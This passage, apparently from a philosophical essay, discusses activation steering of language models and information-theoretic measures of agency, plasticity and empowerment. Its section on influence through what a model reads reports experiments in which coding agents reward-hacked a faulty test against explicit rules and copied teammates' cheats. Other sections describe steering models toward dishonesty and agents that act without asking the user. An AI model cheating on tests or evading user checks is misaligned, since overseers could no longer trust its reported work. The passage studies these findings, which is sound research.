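To find v, an engineer compares texts that differ only in the behaviour she cares about. One of Braun's questions offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The engineer runs the model on the question followed by the impatient answer, then on the same question followed by the patient one. Each time she records the numbers at layer 13 where the answer appears, and she subtracts the second list from the first. Most of what the two texts share, such as the topic of money, cancels out. Braun repeated this for 250 questions per behaviour and took the average:

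v = (1/n) Σ [h(question i, impatient answer) − h(question i, patient answer)]

If the method works, the vector v is the direction in which the model's activity moves when it gives an impatient answer, and adding v to that activity while the model processes a new question makes an impatient answer more likely.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made vectors for character traits in this way. For altruism, they had Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be selfless and under instructions to be selfish, then subtracted the average activity in the selfish answers from that in the selfless ones. They then had the model play the dictator game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. Without steering, the model gave $15 on average. With α set to 3, the software added three times the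 altruism vector at layer 20 of 28, and the last eight layers worked from the altered numbers. The average gift rose to $55, although the description of the game was the same and neither asked the model to be generous nor gave it a reason to be.

The model's explanations changed too. The word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer when α was −3 and hardly ever when it was 3, while "kind" showed the opposite pattern. But what the model said sometimes didn't match what it did. In a game where the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation, ratings of how altruistic it sounded tripled as α rose from 0 to 5, while the payments grew by only half. A forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving toward a partner who had betrayed its trust, but the model sent that partner less money. A steered model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what caused its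 choices.

### An unreliable dial

Engineers can steer models toward many kinds of concepts. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for every layer, using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and added all the vectors at once. They steered models toward particular human languages, programming languages, science subjects, dishonesty and Shakespearean English. They also combined vectors to produce dishonest answers in verse. The right steering strength varied by concept and model.

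In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had Llama 3.1-8B play the dictator game, giving it a persona with a gender and an age, and $20 that it could share with another player. The model correctly calculated both players' final balances in 571 of 1,000 unsteered trials. In those trials, it gave away half the money 65% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Ma then built a vector for the difference between female and male personas and kept only the part that pointed toward giving. Ma ran 1,000 trials with this vector added at each of the 1,891 combinations of 31 layers and 61 strengths, some negative.

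In 320 combinations (16.92%), the female persona had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything. In 315 of those, it made giving more likely, even though many of the combinations subtracted the vector instead of adding it. The strength of the injection was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect. Ma concludes that such vectors can alter how a persona affects decisions, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Before any steering, the female persona already made giving slightly more likely, though the effect was not statistically significant. If that was the effect's true size and the vectors changed nothing, about a fifth of the combinations would still have been significant by chance, nearly all of them in the same direction.

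Braun's results help explain why some vectors fail. Braun tested 36 behaviours on 500 new questions each. Steering worked on average for many of them, but its effect varied a great deal from question to question, and on some questions it pushed the model *away* from the intended behaviour. Two features of the contrasting examples predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer:

- The differences between paired answers all pointed in roughly the same direction.
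- The model's activity for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters along the steering vector.

If the differences point in many directions, their average doesn't describe any of them well. Braun suggests that the model doesn't represent such behaviours along a single straight line, so adding a fixed vector is too crude a way to steer them.

Increasing the steering strength α doesn't solve the problem. At extreme strengths, Sun and Zhang's model gave reasons that didn't match its choices and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

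### Steering toward independence

An engineer can also steer an agent's autonomy in the engineering sense, which is how readily it acts without asking. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried this on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The agent had 50 tasks and tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user questions. Applying the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Above a strength of 5, the agent made no tool calls on any task.

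Yap also made vectors for persistence, deference, eagerness to use tools and attitude to risk. All five mainly affected the same tendency, whether the agent goes ahead or defers to the user, which Yap calls an "agency axis". The name is a little misleading, because an agent that asks a sensible question is also pursuing its goal. Steering along this axis seems to change how the agent goes about its task more than whether it is an agent.

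In one of Yap's comparisons, readings of a single network's activity predicted the risk trait and the tool-use trait about equally well. But the tool-use vector led the agent to use more tools, whereas the risk vector only suppressed its behaviour. An observer can therefore predict a trait from a direction in the network even when that direction gives her no useful way to change the trait.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose "agency sliders" for three traits: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it works without oversight, and how persistently it pursues goals. A controller would measure each trait while the agent runs and keep adjusting α to hold the trait at a chosen level. They had not yet tested the idea, and Braun's and Yap's findings suggest it would work for some traits and not others.

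### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Beth woke up surprised by her new desires. A model may sometimes detect an injected state too, although this doesn't show whether it feels anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. Lindsey then injected vectors for concepts such as dust or poetry. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's output. With "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger injections often produced garbled text.

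Other models may register more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied any injection, although its internal activity showed clear signs of one until the last layers, where the signs faded. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models that have only been pre-trained lack the circuit responsible for detection, and that a small trained addition improved detection by 75%. Developers could therefore probably build models that are much better at detecting injections.

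Lindsey also found that an injection can lead a model to accept a word it didn't choose as intended. The experimenters placed the word "bread" in a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model called it an accident. But if they also injected a "bread" vector into its activity just before that word, the model accepted the word as deliberate. This matters for guidance control, which requires people to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what they do. If an operator can plant both an output and the model's grounds for claiming it, the model's claim that it intended the output is very weak evidence that it did.

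Models can occasionally recover while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability reasonably well, apart from a reference to optics. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 steered replies. Instructing it to stop whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised this to 14.8%. Four smaller models restarted and improved their answers less than 1% of the time.

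Much of this self-correction is probably ordinary proofreading. When McKenzie and colleagues started an unsteered model off with off-topic text, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. It is harder to explain why the steered model, after correcting itself, kept to the topic better than the on-topic text it had just written could account for. However, the vectors in these experiments concerned irrelevant subjects, and a model steered toward meanness might not detect a mistake in anything it wrote.

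### Influence through what a model reads

Text can change a model's behaviour as much as a vector can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents wrote computer programs. One of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which its instructions forbade. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

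The agents were responding partly to how the cheat was described in the record. Vaid showed them identical code and changed only the label, and they copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding to the record that auditors had since overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to about 20%.

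The cheating rate was still high, at 68%, after an audit had condemned the cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents a method that passed the test, even when it labelled that method as wrong. But acceptance by a faulty test is a poor reason to break an explicit rule. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so seeing them did not make cheating inevitable. The influence also depended on the conversation continuing. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

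### Does the change go around the model's handling of reasons?

The psychologists bypassed Beth's capacity to assess reasons. When the shop tells its agent about forged letters, by contrast, the agent has a claim to assess, and should rely on it less if the customer's hospital confirms her stay by telephone. A strictness vector contains no claim that the agent could find doubtful, out of date or irrelevant to this customer. Further training is usually like the vector in this respect, because it changes the weights whether or not the agent could have raised a good objection.

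Yap found that the autonomy vector had no effect if it was present only while the model wrote its reply. It had to be present while the model was processing the task. So the vector alters how the model takes in its situation, a little like a drug that makes someone irritable before she opens her post. The steered model still assesses the task, but it doesn't assess the change the vector has made.

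Bypassing doesn't always excuse the agent. Mele's Carl seemed responsible for his snacks because he could resist the implanted urges and did so about 95% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself in under 4% of its steered replies, though the researchers had chosen steering strengths that would make most first attempts go badly. A weaker vector might leave a model in something like Carl's position, especially if the model could detect it. At present, most steered models are in a position much closer to Beth's, except that the change ends when the engineer stops adding the vector.

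### Does the steered process still respond to reasons?

This depends on strength, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that shows how. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", after showing it up to 128 example answers from a character with, say, psychopathic traits. They also added steering vectors for the same traits. The logarithm of the odds that the model answered in character was close to a simple sum:

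log odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's starting inclination, α is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. Because k is below one, each further example adds less. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used in the fitting.

We can apply the same idea to the refund agent, assuming that steering adds a fixed amount to the score for "pay". As before, the temperature is 1, and "pay" scores 2 higher than "refuse" with a hospital letter and 2 lower with a restaurant bill.

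| Amount that steering adds | Pays after hospital letter | Pays after restaurant bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 points |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | Under 1 point |

A small push makes the agent more generous, but it still distinguishes the two customers. A large push leaves the letter's effect on the scores unchanged, but the agent pays almost everyone. It might still refuse an outrageous claim, which would satisfy the weak reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. That seems to be a fault in their requirement, since what the agent reads barely affects its decisions if it pays for restaurant bills 99.8% of the time.

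Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula breaks down when α is large, presumably because the vector pushes the network's activity outside its normal range. Beyond that point, the network may no longer respond to anything. Yap's agent, for example, stopped acting at strengths above 5 rather than becoming recklessly independent.

### Whose intention explains the output?

Deery and Nahmias's test identifies the most robust cause of an action, which depends on the feature of the action we want to explain. Suppose an engineer steers the refund agent toward leniency, and it pays a customer who was ill but refuses one who sent a restaurant bill. The engineer's intention best explains the agent's general leniency, because the agent would have been lenient with almost any run of customers. But her intention explains little about why it paid this customer and refused that one, so we also have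 to mention the letter and the bill.

Experiments with steered models support this division. Yap's steered agent ran code and searched the web to do what the user had asked, so it was still pursuing a goal, though steering had changed how boldly it did so. Ma's steered models worked out the final balances correctly in 571 to 659 of every 1,000 trials, no worse than the unsteered model. One can reasonably attribute the boldness or generosity to the operator and still say that the model made the particular choice.

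The more persistently an operator corrects a model, the more her intention explains its behavior. An operator who sets α once is like Dennett's gunner, who makes no further corrections. On the questions where Braun's vectors backfired, her intention explains the answer poorly or not at all. The controller that Boddy and Joseph propose would be more like Dennett's pilot, correcting the agent whenever the trait drifted from the chosen level. If the controller worked, the operator's intention would be by far the most robust cause of the trait.

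When steering makes a model's output incoherent, the engineer has caused that output but usually didn't intend it. Similarly, if Black's device gave Jones a seizure in the voting booth, nobody would have voted. The engineer would be responsible for the breakdown, but the garbled text wouldn't reflect a decision by her or the model.

### "It is all just numbers"

A sceptic may say there is no fact about which changes persuade the model and which tamper with it, because a letter, a round of training and a steering vector all change numbers in the same computation.

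The research gives this objection a good deal of support. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, examples and steering add to the same total, so one can replace the other. If b is −6, γ is 1 and k is one half, the model needs 36 examples before it is as likely as not to answer in character. If steering adds 3 to the total, it needs only 9. Sun and Zhang found that written instructions to be altruistic move a model's activity along their altruism vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links chatbots' usual helpful character to a single direction in their activity, and reports that deliberate prompts, and even some ordinary conversations, can push a model away from that character.

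But the same reasoning would erase the distinction for people. An argument and an electrode both change the firing of neurons, and a surgeon could perhaps use an electrode to produce the same state as an argument. We can still tell them apart by what the change depends on. The argument would have had a different effect if its premises had been obviously false, while the electrode would deliver the same current regardless of what is true.

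That test works on models too. Vaid changed a label from "accepted" to "rejected" and the agents' behaviour changed with it. A steering vector adds the same numbers whether the customer's letter is honest or forged. In the formula, only the term for examples can track a reason, because it depends on what the examples contain, while the steering term stays constant whatever the model reads.

The sceptic is right that the boundary doesn't fall neatly between the three routes. A hundred sample answers from a psychopath enter a model as text, but they contain no argument for being ruthless. At most they are evidence about which character the model is meant to play in the conversation. Giving a model these answers is closer to hypnosis than to persuasion.

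A vector could in principle make a model more responsive to good reasons. Suppose the refund agent tends to ignore hospital letters with an unusual layout, and an engineer finds a vector that makes it take them into account. The engineer would bypass the agent's judgment to make the change, but afterwards that judgment would respond to a good reason it used to miss. This is comparable to Buckareff's reliable implant, which takes over from a damaged part of Plum's brain and leaves Plum to make the decisions.

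## Measuring how far a system acts and how far it is acted on

The hospital letter influences the refund agent's decision, and the decision influences what the agent reads next. Information theory can measure both influences in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its observations have some influence on its actions and its actions have some influence on its later observations.

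### Influence in bits

Their starting point is mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y, on average. It has the same value in both directions, so it can't show whether X influences Y or Y influences X. In 1990 James Massey got around this by using the order of events. Suppose that a system and its environment take turns for n turns, so that the system's action A₁ comes first, then the observation O₁, then A₂, then O₂, and so on. Massey's directed information from actions to observations is

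I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For each turn, we work out how much the actions so far tell us about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already told us, and then add up the results. In the other direction, the formula is

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on actions the system's plasticity. They call the influence of actions on observations its empowerment, a term Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005.

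The environment also produces symbols in response to symbols, so we can treat it as a system too. It follows almost directly from the definitions that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for instance, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Likewise, if we treat the refund agent's maker as its environment, her influence over the agent is the agent's plasticity. A system with no plasticity would not be an agent at all, so her influence can't simply count against its agency.

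Too much influence is a problem, though. Plasticity and empowerment add up to the total information that actions and observations share, and this has an upper limit:

plasticity + empowerment = I(A₁…Aₙ ; O₁…Oₙ) ≤ n × log₂ k

Here k is the smaller of the number of possible actions and the number of possible observations. If actions and observations are both binary, the limit is one bit per turn. (Abel and colleagues write the length of a window from turn a to turn b as b − a, but their windows include both end turns, so the correct length is b − a + 1. Their version would set the limit for a one-turn window at zero, even though a binary action can carry one bit.) Csaky (2026) proves a related limit in *Prediction and Empowerment*. When everything passes through a narrow connection, such as a slow data link, influence in the two directions has to share the connection's capacity.

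Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a lamp. The mouse receives the most new information at one end of the corridor, where the lever does nothing and the lamp turns on and off at random. It has the most control at the other end, where the lever completely determines whether the lamp is on.

### Four simple systems

We can work out both quantities for some very simple systems. On every turn, the system outputs 0 or 1, and then a screen shows 0 or 1. Half the time the screen repeats the output, and the rest of the time it shows the toss of a fair coin. The screen therefore matches the output 75% of the time. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

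h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 0.81 bits when p is 0.75. The table shows long-run averages in bits per turn. "Unpredictability" is the uncertainty about the next output for someone who has seen everything so far.

| System | Unpredictability | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper: ignores the screen | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
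| Copier: repeats what the screen last showed | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mixture: copies half the time, otherwise flips a coin | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the coin-flipper, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. Learning the coin-flipper's output reduces this to 0.81 bits, a difference of 0.19. With the copier, someone who has seen only its past outputs has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and seeing the screen removes all of it. But someone who has been watching the screen already knows what the copier will output, so seeing the output doesn't help her predict what the screen will show next. Over 100 turns, the copier's plasticity is about 80 bits out of a possible 100, because the screen provides 0.81 bits on every turn except the first, when the copier has nothing to copy.

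The mixture matches the last screen 75% of the time, and the next screen matches the mixture's output 75% of the time. Two successive screens therefore agree with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the next screen given the last one. Learning the mixture's output reduces this to 0.81 bits. The mixture's plasticity equals its empowerment because its output depends on the last screen in the same way that the next screen depends on its output.

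Only the mixture has both quantities above zero. The coin-flipper is the hardest of the four to predict, but nothing it observes affects what it does, so being unpredictable isn't enough for agency. The screen, by contrast, completely determines what the copier does. If the screen showed only coin tosses, the copier's plasticity would reach one bit per turn and use up the whole limit. On this account, an agent must be partly but not completely open to influence.

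It is still strange that the mixture counts as the only agent here. It has no goal, and it differs from the copier only in sometimes ignoring the screen at random.

### Why a deterministic system scores zero

The copier's zero is an example of a general result. Suppose a system follows a single deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed. Anyone who has those observations can work out the actions, so learning the actions can't reduce her uncertainty about the next observation. Every term in the sum for empowerment is therefore zero. Abel and colleagues state the corresponding result for plasticity, which is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment. They explain that such an environment "could not have been otherwise", so the agent has no alternative events to respond to.

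We can see what this means for the refund agent at different temperatures. Suppose that half of its customers send hospital letters and half send restaurant bills, and that the shop's software reports each decision back to the agent. With the same scores as before, the figures in bits per decision are:

| Temperature | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
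| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's empowerment here is the uncertainty about its decision that remains once we have read the customer's letter. If we raise the temperature, the agent decides more arbitrarily and its empowerment goes up. At a temperature close to zero it has none, although it still decides who gets a refund. Empowerment therefore can't be a good measure of the agent's control over refunds.

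Plasticity is more useful because it distinguishes predictability from control. An agent at a temperature close to zero is easy to predict, and so is one that an engineer has steered so strongly that it pays almost everyone. But the letter has a full bit of influence on the first agent, and only about a thousandth of a bit on the second if steering adds 8 to the score for "pay" at a temperature of 1. Csaky similarly distinguishes between forecasters who succeed by finding the hidden facts that determine an outcome and those who succeed by overwriting the outcome so that those facts no longer matter. A maker who studied the agent's weights and a maker who installed a filter that turned every refusal into a payment could both forecast payments perfectly, but only the first maker's forecasts would depend on what the customers had sent.

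The empowerment of a single policy also depends on what the observer knows. For an engineer who knows the seed, the agent is deterministic at every temperature, so its empowerment is always zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves something similar about people. If someone pursues a goal without any randomness, her actions carry as many bits of directed information as they reveal about which goal she has, which is zero if we already know the goal. By this measure, List's order influences what the waiter brings him only if we don't already know that he wants sparkling water, even though the waiter brings it because List ordered it in both cases.

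In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) study agents that maximise plasticity, or how open they are to influence. They prove that their method for finding highly plastic policies needs to consider only deterministic ones. In a test world with two states and two actions, the method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, while the policy with the most empowerment chose its actions partly at random. In a larger world, the plasticity-seeking agent crossed a bridge into a room where every move took it to a random place. It seems that a sensible agent would not maximise either plasticity or empowerment alone.

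### Which policies could it have had?

Empowerment also has a wider definition, which is in fact the more common one. Instead of measuring the influence of the system's actual policy, we take the largest influence that any policy in some set Λ would have:

empowerment of Λ = max over policies in Λ of I(A → O)

Empowerment measures what the system could have brought about if it had behaved differently. In a deterministic environment, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the system's actions could lead to. The refund agent can pay or refuse, and both commands work, so it has one bit of empowerment per decision at any temperature.

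But the score depends entirely on which policies we put in Λ. If we include only the agent's actual policy, and that policy is deterministic, the score is zero again. Adding other deterministic policies makes no difference, because each of them also scores zero, so the maximum is still zero. The score can be above zero only if Λ includes policies that choose at random, even if the agent never would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the best policy "a device for scoring the state", not a model of what the person will do.

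At the other extreme, suppose we allow every policy that the shop's software could carry out. Then the agent's own character does not affect the result. An agent so lenient that no letter could make it refuse would still have one bit of empowerment, and so would a broken program that always printed "pay". Moore's conditional analysis had the same weakness.

We want Λ to contain only the policies that the agent could have followed, but van Inwagen, Lewis and List disagree about what an agent could have done. If we hold the weights and the seed fixed, the agent could have followed only one policy, but if we hold fixed only its beliefs and goals, as List does when he defines agential possibility, several actions may remain open. The formula gives a value in bits for a set of alternatives, but we have to decide beforehand what the alternatives are.

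Abel and colleagues recognise that their definitions raise questions about free will and determinism, and they suggest one way to soften the result about deterministic environments. An agent that can remember only its last five observations may find such an environment unpredictable, because it has forgotten the information it would need to predict what comes next. This resembles List's move to a coarser description, and critics can again object that the openness is only ignorance.

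Plasticity also has a wider definition, but this one keeps the agent's policy fixed and takes the largest influence that observations would have on the agent in any of a set of environments. The result does reflect something about the agent, since the copier responds in some environments, the constant system responds in none, and a deterministic refund agent can reach a full bit. The proposal could therefore require only that the agent would respond to different observations and that different actions would have had different effects. Determined systems can meet both requirements. If we instead require the actual policy to have empowerment above zero, nothing in a deterministic world is an agent, including us. The proposal is much more plausible in its wider form, though it then counts many simple machines as agents.

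### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with randomness by proposing that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on this idea, and notes that the account concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

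Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. If the mouse starts setting off to the left, it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

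A deterministic mouse can pass this test. The copier fails it, because it would go on copying the screen whatever effect its outputs had. The test is similar to a test for reasons-responsiveness, except that the experimenter changes the consequences of actions, whereas someone testing the refund agent changed the letter.

A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. They say the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to changes in the effects of actions, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it is frozen.

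This could be a serious objection to the refund agent, whose weights are also frozen, because it would mean that the agency belongs to the maker's training process and not to the system that reads the letters. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a person in words that her actions now have different effects, and just as possible to tell a language model. If the shop wrote that a fault had made the "pay" command charge customers instead, the agent would probably stop using it. Vaid's coding agents, whose weights were also fixed, copied a cheat less often when the record showed that auditors had overturned its acceptance. A frozen network can therefore adapt within a conversation, and engineers can test how well it does so.

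Kenton and colleagues also consider an agent whose choices a human can override. They treat the override as part of the agent's environment. The agent still makes decisions, and its best policy depends partly on how the override works. So the power to override a system doesn't stop it from being an agent, though it may give the system a reason to behave differently.

An older approach looks only at what a system actually does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. A device description states how a system reacts to each input, while an agent description states a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available step toward it. If D is the probability that device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and G is the probability that agent descriptions give to it, then starting from even odds,

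P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, their method classed it as almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was an agent was 8%. On this measure, a system that moves predictably toward a goal is more likely to count as an agent than one that moves at random.

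Kenton and colleagues object that this method could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it leaves out what the system would do if its circumstances changed. They are right that behaviour alone can mislead us. A long list of stored answers could match everything the refund agent has done, and we could tell the two apart only by changing something the list doesn't cover.

### Is the controller part of the system?

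All of these methods require us to say where the system ends and its surroundings begin. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we must make this choice, and several others, before we can say whether something is an agent. They use four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

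Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on how she is using it. To attribute a goal to a system, we need a principle that excludes silly answers, since otherwise even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Whether something adapts depends on which changes we count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but its response to any given input never changes. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method depends on which variables we include.

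Measured plasticity and empowerment can change a lot depending on where we draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues mention that the boundary around a learning system can include the random number generator or leave it out. At a temperature of 1, the refund agent has 0.47 bits of plasticity and 0.53 bits of empowerment if the generator is inside the boundary. If the generator is outside, each random draw is another observation, and the agent's observations determine its decisions. The agent then has one bit of plasticity and no empowerment, although it makes the same decisions.

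The same choice arises for a controller. Suppose the maker has installed a filter that, like Black, stands by and turns any refusal into a payment. If the filter is part of the system, the system pays everyone and has no plasticity. If the filter is outside, the agent still responds to letters, but both of its decisions lead to a payment, so it has no empowerment over the refund. Both quantities depend on what would happen in other cases, so they would be the same on a day when only sick customers wrote and the filter did nothing. Empowerment therefore measures leeway. If Frankfurt was right that Jones can be responsible for a vote he couldn't have avoided, a system can act without having any empowerment over the outcome, and the proposal that agents need both plasticity and empowerment is too strict.

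*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency (2026)* objects to letting an outside agent draw a system's boundary, because that agent would need another to draw its own boundary, and so on without end. This is a good objection to the idea that observers *make* things into agents. But it doesn't refute the more modest idea that what we measure depends on where we draw the boundary, just as a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform.

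The best place to draw a system's boundary depends on the purpose. We want to know whether the maker's control takes agency away from the model, so we have to describe the two separately. If we treat them as one system, that system may well be an agent, but we can no longer ask which of them decided to pay.

### What the measures leave out

The definitions of plasticity and empowerment don't include goals, so a person can have more empowerment and yet be less able to get what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two ways a robot might assist a person who has one of four possible goals. In one, the robot lets her flip seven irrelevant switches, but blocks everything that would help her reach any of the goals. This gives her 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. In the other, it freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has, which gives her only 3.7 bits. They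 also describe an interface with two goals that works 90% of the time, and a scrambled version that delivers the wrong goal whenever it works, so the user never gets what she wants. Her behaviour reveals just as much about her goal with either version.

A system can also have high plasticity without learning anything. The copier has high plasticity but is unchanged after a million turns. *Artificial Agency Program (2026)* therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a separate measure of learning, such as how much the system's parameters have changed.

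Measuring influence in bits also doesn't distinguish persuasion from tampering. If only text counts as observation, the agent's measured plasticity leaves out a steering vector's influence, even though the vector changes what the agent does. If the vector counts as an input too, its influence is measured in the same units as the hospital letter's, although only the letter gave the agent a reason.

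None of these methods can determine whether a system's values are its own. Before the psychologists came, Beth responded to what she saw and heard, and she would have changed her plans if her actions had started to have different effects. Both are still true when she wakes up with Chuck's values. An observer who applied Orseau and colleagues' method to her behaviour that morning would find an agent with the clear goal of killing George. Kenton and colleagues do consider how some systems were made, but only to see whether the process that made them would have adapted. To find out whether the values are Beth's own, we would have to know what she was like the day before and what happened to her during the night.
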